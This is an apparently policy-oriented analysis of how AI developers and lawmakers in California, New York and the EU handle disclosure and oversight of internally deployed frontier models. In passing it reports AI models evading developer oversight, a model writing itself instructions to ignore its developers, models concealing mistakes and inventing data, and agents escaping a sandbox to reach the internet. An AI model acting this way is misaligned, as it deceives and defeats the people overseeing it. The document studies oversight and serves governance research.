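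OpenAI may publish a first notice while it is still investigating. It may delay the details for legal or security reasons, or to give the owner of faulty software time to fix it. When the importance of a case is uncertain, the policy favours publication. Employees who disagree with a decision to keep an incident private can take it to senior leadership. By November, according to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group was settling staff disagreements about publication. OpenAI also says that it searches for incidents without waiting for employees to report them, and that it investigates failures of its safeguards even when they cause no harm.

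The policy gives many people inside the company a way to start the process, and it sets deadlines that outsiders can cite. Both are improvements on the wiki episode. But employees make every decision about what to publish, and if the count of days begins only after the teams have assigned a track, a case could wait for some time without missing a deadline. Incidents that affect other organisations go on the slowest track, although there are good reasons to give a victim time to make repairs. The July disclosure came two days after the alarm, which suggests that OpenAI can at least issue a first notice quickly in such cases.

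Along with the framework, OpenAI disclosed six incidents. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models being trained as part of GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Fried and Sabin report that the earliest incident happened in October, so it took at least ten months to become public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all of this behaviour within the last six months, so it may have discovered the October incident long after it happened. A publishing deadline can't shorten that delay, because the company first has to notice the problem.

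Incidents have some advantages as triggers for public attention. They are concrete, they usually have dates, and an affected outsider may report them even if the developer doesn't. Hugging Face did so in July, and researchers did so in September using traces on DSEwiki. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' misconduct in May, but it became public only in August, after the intrusion had prompted an investigation. Without a victim outside the company, it might have stayed private for much longer.

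However, incident reports cover only problems that someone notices. If a model behaves well while taking over a large share of a company's research, nobody has a reason to file a report under OpenAI's policy. Staff could come to depend on the model completely without any public discussion of whether they should. The policy is useful for learning about misbehaviour, but it is a poor substitute for notice that a company has started using a new model.

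### The September stop

The first serious case under the new policy came within four days. On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the public internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot, though it was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October.

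| Event | Time after the agent reached the internet |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the behaviour | Within 15 minutes |
| A person begins to review it | About 3 minutes after detection |
| Staff stop the run | About 2.5 hours |
| News reports carry OpenAI's account | 7 days or slightly less |
| Training and evaluation resume | 11 days |
| OpenAI publishes a detailed post on its new containment | 33 days |

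Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alarm led OpenAI to investigate properly. The stop was slower than it should have been. In August OpenAI had said that staff who receive an alert of the most serious kind should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was of that kind, they missed the target by more than an hour and a half. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop.

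Staff stopped the run in two and a half hours, but the public waited up to a week for an account of the incident. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a company doesn't need to understand what happened to stop a run, only to publish a reliable account. The wait was also consistent with the new policy, because the sixth business day after the incident was 28 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) appeared on 27 September, when the pause was still in force.

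This timing matters more than the length of the wait. In August the public heard about a pause only after it had ended. In September it learned that OpenAI had not yet decided when to resume, and that before resuming the company would confirm it had closed the gap in its controls, then carry out more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break through the defences.

OpenAI itself set those conditions and judged whether it had met them. In its account, as quoted by IANS, it again says only that "we" decided to pause, and names no responsible person or group. Work resumed four days after the IANS report, and nothing indicates that anyone outside the company had to agree. On 24 October, Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported the date of the resumption, a day after OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the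 strengthened defences. If OpenAI made no earlier announcement, outsiders waited about three weeks to learn that the pause had ended, much longer than they had waited to learn that it had begun.

A company should be able to stop a dangerous run without consulting anyone. It can reasonably be required to consult others before restarting, because the danger doesn't grow while the models are idle. A delay still costs money and holds up research, including safety research, and OpenAI says that the improvements after July came at "great cost". But a few more days for an outside check would have been a modest addition to an eleven-day pause. Four days is far too short to recruit and brief a citizens' panel. A standing body, meaning a permanent group that doesn't have to be convened for each question, might have had time to give an opinion on whether an independent expert should confirm the repair.

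On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of an activity. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases, and OpenAI concedes that it can't yet match those industries' rigour.

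OpenAI already had a safety case of some sort for the run that went wrong. It had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. Publishing a safety case before training resumed would have let outsiders see and question the company's assumptions, though they might not have found the mistake.

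### Three stages and the reviews between them

By 18 November OpenAI had set out a more general system of safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. Each review covers the model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI says it may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The step from research to staff use matters most for internal deployment. Before that step, OpenAI checks the model for particular failures, such as a tendency to evade security restrictions. It also replays records of employees' earlier work in Codex, its programming tool, to see how the new model would have behaved. Anthropic used a similar method in its review of Mythos Preview. But the records come from tasks that staff gave to older models, so replaying them can't show how a stronger model would handle the harder tasks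 it is likely to get.

Once the model passes, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's own systems, including Slack and the source code, so the company relies less on sealed environments and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models do at this stage. Employees who use Codex must normally also use Auto-Review, a program that looks for potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user.

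OpenAI brings in external testers only at the stage before a public release, when it also reviews again the alerts that arose during staff use. In the published sequence, outsiders test a model after employees have given it access to the company's own code. The independent assessors OpenAI began to embed in November may be able to examine models earlier.

日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, so its involvement does not seem to be automatic. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Having to answer to the committee is useful when OpenAI's managers are under pressure to move quickly. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and this kind of oversight doesn't require the company to tell the public that a decision is coming.

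### Whether outsiders can use these decision points

OpenAI now has a named review before it gives a new model to its staff. In its published descriptions, it doesn't promise to announce these reviews in advance, publish their dates, or accept outside comments. The decision is now easier to locate inside the company, and someone can later ask who approved it and on what evidence, but people outside still can't tell when one is about to be made.

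OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a chapter on the internal deployment of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Such a chapter comes too late to affect the staff's first use of the model it describes. A research model like the one behind the July intrusion would normally have no system card, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

OpenAI could cite the usual worry about thieves and competitors, and could also object that frequent notices about minor versions would soon become meaningless. Expert assessors with access to internal systems can also ask better questions than members of the public who know only a model's name and a date. These objections are weaker against a short notice about a substantially stronger model, particularly as OpenAI was willing to announce its worries about Astra within a day. Such a notice would take little effort to produce because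 the review now marks a definite moment.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. The company counts both internal and external use as deployment. If public institutions examined a model just before its external deployment, they would see it after employees had connected it to the company's code and infrastructure. To influence the decision to deploy it internally, they would need access before the review that leads to staff use, and OpenAI would have to tell them when that review was due.

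## California and New York: a quarterly report on internal use

California and New York have both passed laws that cover AI models whether or not a developer releases them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same rule. Both rules could therefore apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which may never be released.

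Only California's law is in force so far. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. Those changes came in a second bill, introduced on 6 January 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed the second bill on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). That bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the December text, so older descriptions of the act may be wrong. Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

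### What the laws require

Both laws apply to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. A model trained with less computing power falls outside both laws, however capable it is. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the California statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

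Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover the enormous economic and political power that a company might gain from a secret model, which was one of the two outcomes Stix and colleagues feared most.

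Both laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so staff use doesn't count, however many employees are involved. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count either. A developer must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new model. A system card can serve as this report. These rules leave some doubt about Claude Mythos Preview, which partners had for several weeks before Anthropic published its system card. No report was due yet if the partners were mainly evaluating the model, but one seems to have been due earlier if they were mainly using it to fix their own software and it was above the computing threshold.

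The California and New York laws require each large developer to publish and follow a framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The company must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

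| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
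| Recipient of the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to have a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition keeps a developer from postponing its report by putting off the determination. This is an improvement on a deadline like the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which starts only when the company makes a determination.

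### Incidents that don't qualify

Both laws set their shortest deadlines for reporting incidents, but these deadlines apply to very few events. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or bodily injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

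OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July didn't meet this standard, according to California officials cited by Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Pho also reports that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier, stricter bill. The officials' conclusion is understandable given the statute's wording. Nobody was hurt, there was no sign of losses near $1 billion, and the models were taking a hacking test when they escaped. The few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic reported with early versions of Mythos Preview probably wouldn't have qualified either. Some involved attempts to hide rule-breaking, but Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low.

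The quarterly summaries might have missed OpenAI's model as well. SB 53 lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" as separate sources of catastrophic risk, but requires summaries only about internal use. A company could argue that testing a research prototype is development. But staff were running the model, so the testing could plausibly count as internal use too. Each incident report also has to state whether internal use was involved.

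The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for recommendations on widening the definition to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, and on whether independent organisations should verify the risk assessments that companies file. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the recommendations, which the state released on 18 November. They include broader incident reporting, independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. These are proposals, and the 2025 duties are still the ones that bind developers.

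### From January to March

Exact dates make Kwon and Casper's example of a system that changes between reports easier to judge. Suppose a company assesses a system on 15 January and files its quarterly summary on 31 March. Throughout February, engineers retrain the system daily, connect it to new tools and give it a larger part in their work. By 31 March the assessment is 75 days old. The summary may describe the January system accurately, but staff no longer use that version.

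If the company assesses the system again on 15 April and files its next summary on 30 June, the state learns of the February changes 149 days after they began. Any training data the system produced in those five months may already have been used to train another model.

Kwon and Casper think the company could avoid reporting sooner by treating each small change as immaterial under its own criteria. For a purely internal system, it wouldn't need to do that. SB 53 requires developers to explain when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new disclosure, but that disclosure is the public report that accompanies deployment. If nobody outside the company gets the system, even an obviously major change doesn't require a new report.

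The longest time that a new use can go unreported is the interval between two assessments plus the delay between the second assessment and its filing. The result depends heavily on how the company arranges its work:

| Arrangement | Longest wait before a new use appears in a summary |
|---|---|
| Quarterly summary, with the assessment current on the filing date | About 92 days |
| Quarterly summary, with an assessment that closes 30 days before filing | About 122 days |
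| The dates in the example, for a use that starts on 16 January | 165 days |
| Summary every six months, with the assessment current on the filing date | About 184 days |
| The company doesn't assess the new use | No limit |

The last row is possible because the laws require a summary of "any assessment" but set no date by which a company must assess a new use. The company's own framework may set one, and a company that ignores its framework risks a penalty. A developer could get the six-month schedule more easily in California, where it only has to specify a reasonable alternative and inform the state in writing, than in New York, where the office has to agree.

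Quarterly summaries are more useful for tracking slow developments. A model that stayed internal for six months, as GPT-4 did, would normally appear in one or two of them before its release. If a company reported the same measures each time, officials could also see trends, such as a decline in the share of the model's work that people check.

Quarterly summaries are much less useful for catching a decision while it is still open. Anthropic took 24 hours to review Mythos Preview before opening it to staff, so a summary could only have described the decision afterwards. A summary filed on 31 March would have reached California 35 days after staff use began, five days after the leak in Fortune but a week before the system card. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic filed a summary that day or mentioned the model in it.

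More frequent filing would shorten the wait without changing this. Kwon and Casper suggest that the law could instead require a new assessment after specific events, such as a model showing sophisticated deception in tests, taking on a listed type of task or gaining access to a sensitive system. The European Union's code of practice already uses some triggers like these. They track real changes more closely than fixed dates do, but companies might train models to pass the relevant tests, and regulators would have to keep the list up to date. Someone inside the company would also still have to notice the change and report it honestly.

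### What "extensively" could mean

Neither law defines "extensively", which Kwon and Casper identify as a critical ambiguity. The word has a narrower effect than their account suggests, because it appears only in the provision on reviewing assessments before a decision. The duty to send summaries covers internal use of any extent. But the review is the part of these laws that comes before the decision, and a company that never considers its use extensive may never have to conduct one.

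A threshold based on the number of staff with access would have worked well for Mythos Preview, because somebody had to approve the move from a small test group to wide use. A limit of, say, 100 employees would have required a review before that move, and compliance would be simple to check from account records. However, a few researchers can now run thousands of agents, as in OpenAI's example of 10,000 working on one mathematical problem, so a company could keep the number of users low while the model did an enormous amount of work.

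Measuring the share of computing power would catch that case. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to internally deployed ones, averaged over a month. But a share tends to rise gradually. If the legal limit were 10% and a model used 4% in January, 8% in February and 13% in March, it would cross the limit in March without anyone having made a decision that day, and the company might find out only when it added up the month's logs. A company could also stay under the limit by splitting one model into several variants and counting each separately.

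The degree of autonomy is closest to the danger. Charnock and colleagues would ask whether a model usually works without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Autonomy can also rise gradually, because employees who trust a model check it less. But some increases are discrete, because an administrator has to change a setting before a model can launch a training run or alter important code without a person's approval. A rule could require a review before that change.

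| Measure | When it would create a decision point | How a company could avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | Before access widens beyond a set number | Let a few people run many agents |
| Share of computing | When use passes a set percentage, often noticed only afterwards | Split the model into variants |
| Degree of autonomy | Before the model gets a new permission | Let human checking become a formality without changing any permission |

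The best rule would probably combine two of these, requiring one review before wide staff access and another before a model is allowed to act on critical systems without approval. Both stages already exist in companies' procedures, so the rule wouldn't have to create them. Computing power would be more useful as a backstop for heavy use not caught by either review.

For now each developer can choose its own interpretation of "extensive use". It must publish its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any materially changed version with a justification within 30 days of the change. Outsiders can therefore see a company's definition, if it offers one, before the company applies it to a particular model. They can object to a weak definition without knowing that any new model exists.

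California's yearly review of definitions may not help with this word. The Department of Technology has to consider the views of academics, industry and others, but only on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". New York's act has a section on rulemaking authority, which might allow the state to clarify the word. A public panel could usefully discuss where to draw the line. The months after 1 January 2027, when New York's office begins its work, would be a good time to offer an answer.

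### Who reads the summaries

In California, developers send their summaries through a confidential online portal run by the Office of Emergency Services. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

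SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports it receives from developers, but not the summaries. It allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. Kwon and Casper describe this power as if it covered reports in general. Under the text of the law, though, the office might have no clear way to pass on a worrying summary.

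New York's rules give other officials more access. The new office may share summaries with any government body and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The public is still excluded, although the exemption from the state's records law appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to assessments under section 1421, while the duty to send summaries is in section 1422.

By early December 2026 SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, long enough for any developer on the standard schedule to have made three quarterly filings. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* shows that the portal accepts both incident reports and summaries, but doesn't list who has filed. The public record doesn't seem to show how many summaries the state has received or whether it has acted on any of them. The annual reports may not provide this information either. California's,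 which starts in 2027, covers incidents and employees' warnings in anonymised form. New York's starts in 2028 and may include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could discuss internal use in general terms.

It is also unclear what officials could do if a summary alarmed them. Neither law lets them stop a company from using a model internally or set conditions on its use. California's attorney general can sue a developer for failing to send a required document, breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but a developer that honestly summarizes a dangerous practice may not be violating the law.

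In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the basic approach. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules might lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed, so they favour a law that first generates evidence. Companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies would verify it. The company side is in place, but Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. California now has a separate law for certifying independent verification organisations, but the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria.

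Even with verification, the schedule would help only the people who can read the reports. An official in Sacramento knows roughly when to expect the next summary and can prepare questions. A citizens' panel that wanted to discuss the same model wouldn't learn that the summary had arrived, or that the model existed. Officials could represent the public's interest without telling the public anything, as they do in other fields that involve secrets, but these laws give them little authority to act on what they learn.

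A modest improvement would be to publish the date of each filing and whether it covers a model substantially stronger than the company's public ones. New York already requires some facts about filings to be public. Its law requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) the office must publish a list of developers that have done so, though the list will not identify their internal models.

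### What developers could disclose

Neither law specifies what a summary must contain. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four categories to fill this gap, which a company could answer in a public report, a private one, or both. They acknowledge that answering has drawbacks.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would report | Main costs | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
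| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to public ones, its scores on tests of AI research, its share of computing power | Rivals learn about strategy and may speed up | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish only approximate computing figures |
| Usage | Which tasks the model does, how long it works alone, how much of its work experts review | Rivals learn about working methods; bad publicity | Publish a broad summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
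| Safeguards | How the company monitors the model and tests its own monitoring | Attackers, or the model itself, learn what to evade | Send sensitive details through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses are banned, who has access, how the company responds to bad behaviour | Weak procedures become visible | Let outsiders review them confidentially |

The worry about racing deserves the most attention. If a company revealed that it had moved a large part of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only rough figures, or restricting them to regulators and outsiders under confidentiality agreements, which should reduce the risk. Rivals may also guess a good deal from what companies already disclose. Anthropic, for instance, has revealed that its staff became on average four times as productive with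 Mythos Preview.

Charnock and colleagues would keep descriptions of a company's monitoring software out of public reports, because such descriptions could directly help an attacker. They distinguish these from descriptions of how the company trains its models to behave well, which tell an attacker little. But sharing details of the monitoring with carefully chosen outsiders can improve security. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

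They deal less well with the problem of embarrassment. A company that has to report its faults may avoid looking for them, and a company with poor controls may excuse itself by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Confidential review reduces the first problem, but it also removes public pressure that might have led to better controls. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies eventually benefit from finding weaknesses early. That is probably true of weaknesses that could hurt the company itself, but less clear for risks that fall mainly on other people.

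Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies unwilling to answer everything start with four items: which behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems human experts review. The last item would be especially informative about how much a company depends on its own models, but they suggest that it may belong in private summaries to regulators because it could expose gaps in oversight. Many of their other remedies also make disclosure safer for the company by keeping the details from the public.

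They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in a system card, because a system card may omit work that didn't contribute to the released model. Their 90-day limit is close to the schedule in the two laws. They also take up a proposal that companies should report whenever a change undermines their last published safety case. A report after a large jump in ability would be long, while one after a quiet quarter could mostly confirm the previous version. They acknowledge that frequent changes could still tempt companies to rush their reports.

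Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily verify any of this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because published frameworks create a written record that others can later hold against them. This seems too optimistic. A written record helps only if the truth comes out, and with an internal model that may never happen unless an employee speaks up. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations. Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

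Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running and how long each has lasted, but left both questions out as lower priorities. That may be the right choice for judging how dangerous a model is, but the start date of a deployment is one of the most valuable facts a company could disclose to anyone who wants to respond in time. If companies report every 90 days, the date could still arrive almost three months late. It could arrive sooner in a report triggered by a significant change, if the company counted giving its staff a new model as significant.

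## The European Union: when a model used only in-house counts as on the market

California and New York mention internal use in their laws, but the European Union's AI Act of 2024 doesn't clearly state whether it covers a model that only the developer's staff use. If it does, the developer may have to assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and answer questions from the European Commission, which can fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. If it doesn't, the developer has none of these duties for that model, however capable it is.

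The difficulty comes from a distinction between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model is the trained network alone. It becomes an AI system when somebody adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act covers companies that place systems on the market or put them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". For general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market. A company that builds a coding tool for its engineers therefore seems to have put a system into service. It is less clear that the company has placed the model inside the tool on the market, since nobody outside the company can get it. This matters because the duties concerning large-scale risks attach to the model.

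### Reading the provisions together

In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) argues that the relevant articles are consistent with one another and cover most in-house use, though he still treats the question as open.

Under Article 2(1), the Act applies to foreign developers that put a system into service in the Union, for instance an American company that gives one to staff in a Dublin office. It also applies to anyone in the Union who uses a system under their own authority. It can apply even when the system runs entirely abroad, if people in the Union use its output.

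Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or for the provider's own use in the Union. The definition doesn't require a customer, so a developer would put an in-house system into service on the day its staff in the Union can first use it.

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. Under the AI Act's *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument that the Act covers models used only in-house, because a developer can do little with a bare model. To write code or run experiments, a model needs tools, files and computers, and connecting it to them makes it part of a system. The European Commission's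 AI Act service desk similarly says that AI agents typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have an interface.

A bolder argument is that "placing on the market" already includes supplying something for use in one's own business, as a similar phrase does in the EU's deforestation regulation. Pistillo doubts this, because that reading would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

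He also points out that if Recital 97 didn't extend the Act to models used only in-house, the Act would cover an in-house system built on a narrow, weaker model but not one built on the company's most capable model. Lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that, although they did write lighter rules for general-purpose models in other respects.

The recital also says that a company's duties for a model don't apply when the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But the next sentence adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. These are models as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is one. The order of the two sentences suggests that the exception doesn't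 cover frontier models. A company could reply that the exception is worded to apply "in any case", and that the next sentence only concerns models already within the Act's scope.

A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. This weakens the case for coverage somewhat, because the rule that treats an in-house model as on the market appears only in the recital. A company could argue that lawmakers deliberately left "putting into service" out of the part of Article 2(1) that deals with models. The exception for internal processes also appears only in the recital, so the company couldn't rely heavily on it either.

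### How much the research exemptions exclude

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market.

A developer could build a serious argument on these exemptions. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If the company never intends to sell a model, everything its staff do with it arguably happens before that point. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is also a broad term that includes technological development and privately funded work. On this view, a laboratory that uses its own model to study and improve AI is doing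 what the exemptions were meant to protect.

Pistillo argues that the Article 2(8) exemption covers work on a system only before anyone puts it into service, so it ends when staff start using the system for their jobs. He argues that Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, because it covers only models developed "specifically" for the "sole" purpose of scientific research, and a general-purpose model that writes software, drafts legal documents and analyses experiments has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and exempts it only until the resulting system goes into service.

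The Act doesn't define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. He takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a deliberately flawed model to study how it misbehaves would count as scientific, and so would most work on how models function internally. Finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

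Neither test is very firm. Even an enormous project can be pure science, as the Large Hadron Collider is, and one tonne has no obvious equivalent in computing. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a model might discover a general method of learning that the company uses in its next product. These difficulties matter most for fundamental research. The case for coverage seems clearly better for everyday engineering on commercial models, though only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

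### One in-house model under both readings

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. It builds the model into a coding tool for its engineers, 30 of whom work in Dublin, and they use it to write the code that trains the company's next commercial model. The company never sells the coding model.

| Question | If in-house use counts | If the research exemptions apply |
|---|---|---|
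| Has the company put a system into service? | Yes, it supplied the tool for its own use in the Union | No, the tool is still part of development |
| Is the model on the market? | Yes, because it is part of a system in service | No, nobody outside the company can obtain it |
| Is the work scientific research? | No, it serves a commercial product | Yes, it is privately funded technological research |
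| Does the exception for internal processes apply? | No, the model has systemic risk, and the next product depends on its code | Yes, customers buy a different model and engineers could write the code themselves |
| Result | The company must assess the model's risks and report serious incidents | The company has no duties for this model |

Whether an internal tool is essential to a product could change over time. In the first month, the engineers could probably manage without the tool, but a year later they might not, and its work would then be essential to a product the company sells. Under the Commission's interpretation, the model could come within the law through the kind of gradual reliance that Kwon and Casper describe.

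If the company cut off access for the 30 people in Dublin, it would no longer be supplying the tool for use in the Union, although it might still fall under the Act if they worked with code the tool had written. If it kept both the tool and its output out of Europe, the Act would probably not apply to the coding model at all. The Act would still apply to the next model once the company sold that one in Europe. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer's duties begin when a model's main training starts and continue through all later development. The Commission could therefore learn about the coding model from documents about its successor.

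The European Commission released final guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains that placing a model on the market includes using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The FAQ doesn't explain how to tell when a process is essential, or whether frontier models are covered regardless. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. No later guidance devoted to internal deployment seems to have appeared.

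### What the Code of Practice requires

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code applies only to models already within the Act's scope, so it can't settle the dispute over in-house use. For those models, it goes further into a company's internal affairs than the California and New York laws do.

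Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it reaches the market. They must evaluate the model again when certain things change, such as the computing power used to train or run it, or its tools and permissions. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must therefore make this decision for internal use as well as for release. However, the company makes the decision itself, and Measure 4.1 lets it define its own criteria for acceptable risk.

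Signatories describe the results in a model report for the Commission's AI Office. Measure 7.1 requires the report to explain how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 also requires an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. In the example above, the outline in the commercial model's report might have to mention the coding model if the company planned to keep using it.

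Kwon and Casper note that a company must submit this detailed report when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, they expect regulators to receive mainly the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. But they accept that building a model into an in-house system normally counts as placing it on the market. If that is right, companies should have to submit the report for many in-house models too. The amount the AI Office can learn about these models therefore depends on the same dispute about Recital 97.

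Incident reporting depends less on whether a model has been released. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and it lists serious cybersecurity breaches among its examples. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face fits that description better than it fits California's definition.

### Triggers based on change and on the calendar

Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its model report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because the model gains access to additional tools or runs with more computing power. The duty begins when the company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has materially undermined its earlier argument that the model is safe. Kwon and Casper think this rule has the same weakness as the American laws, which is that the company decides what is material.

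The severity of this weakness depends on what the company compares the model with. Suppose the company treats a gain of 5 points on a 100-point test of AI research as material, and its engineers retrain the model every week.

| What happens over 13 weeks | Compare with the previous week's version | Compare with the last version reported | Report every 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises by 1.5 points a week | No update | Update in week 4, after a gain of 6 points | Report in week 13, after a gain of 19.5 points |
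| The score jumps by 12 points in week 2 | Update in week 2 | Update in week 2 | Report in week 13 |
| The score doesn't change | No update | No update | Report in week 13 that little has changed |

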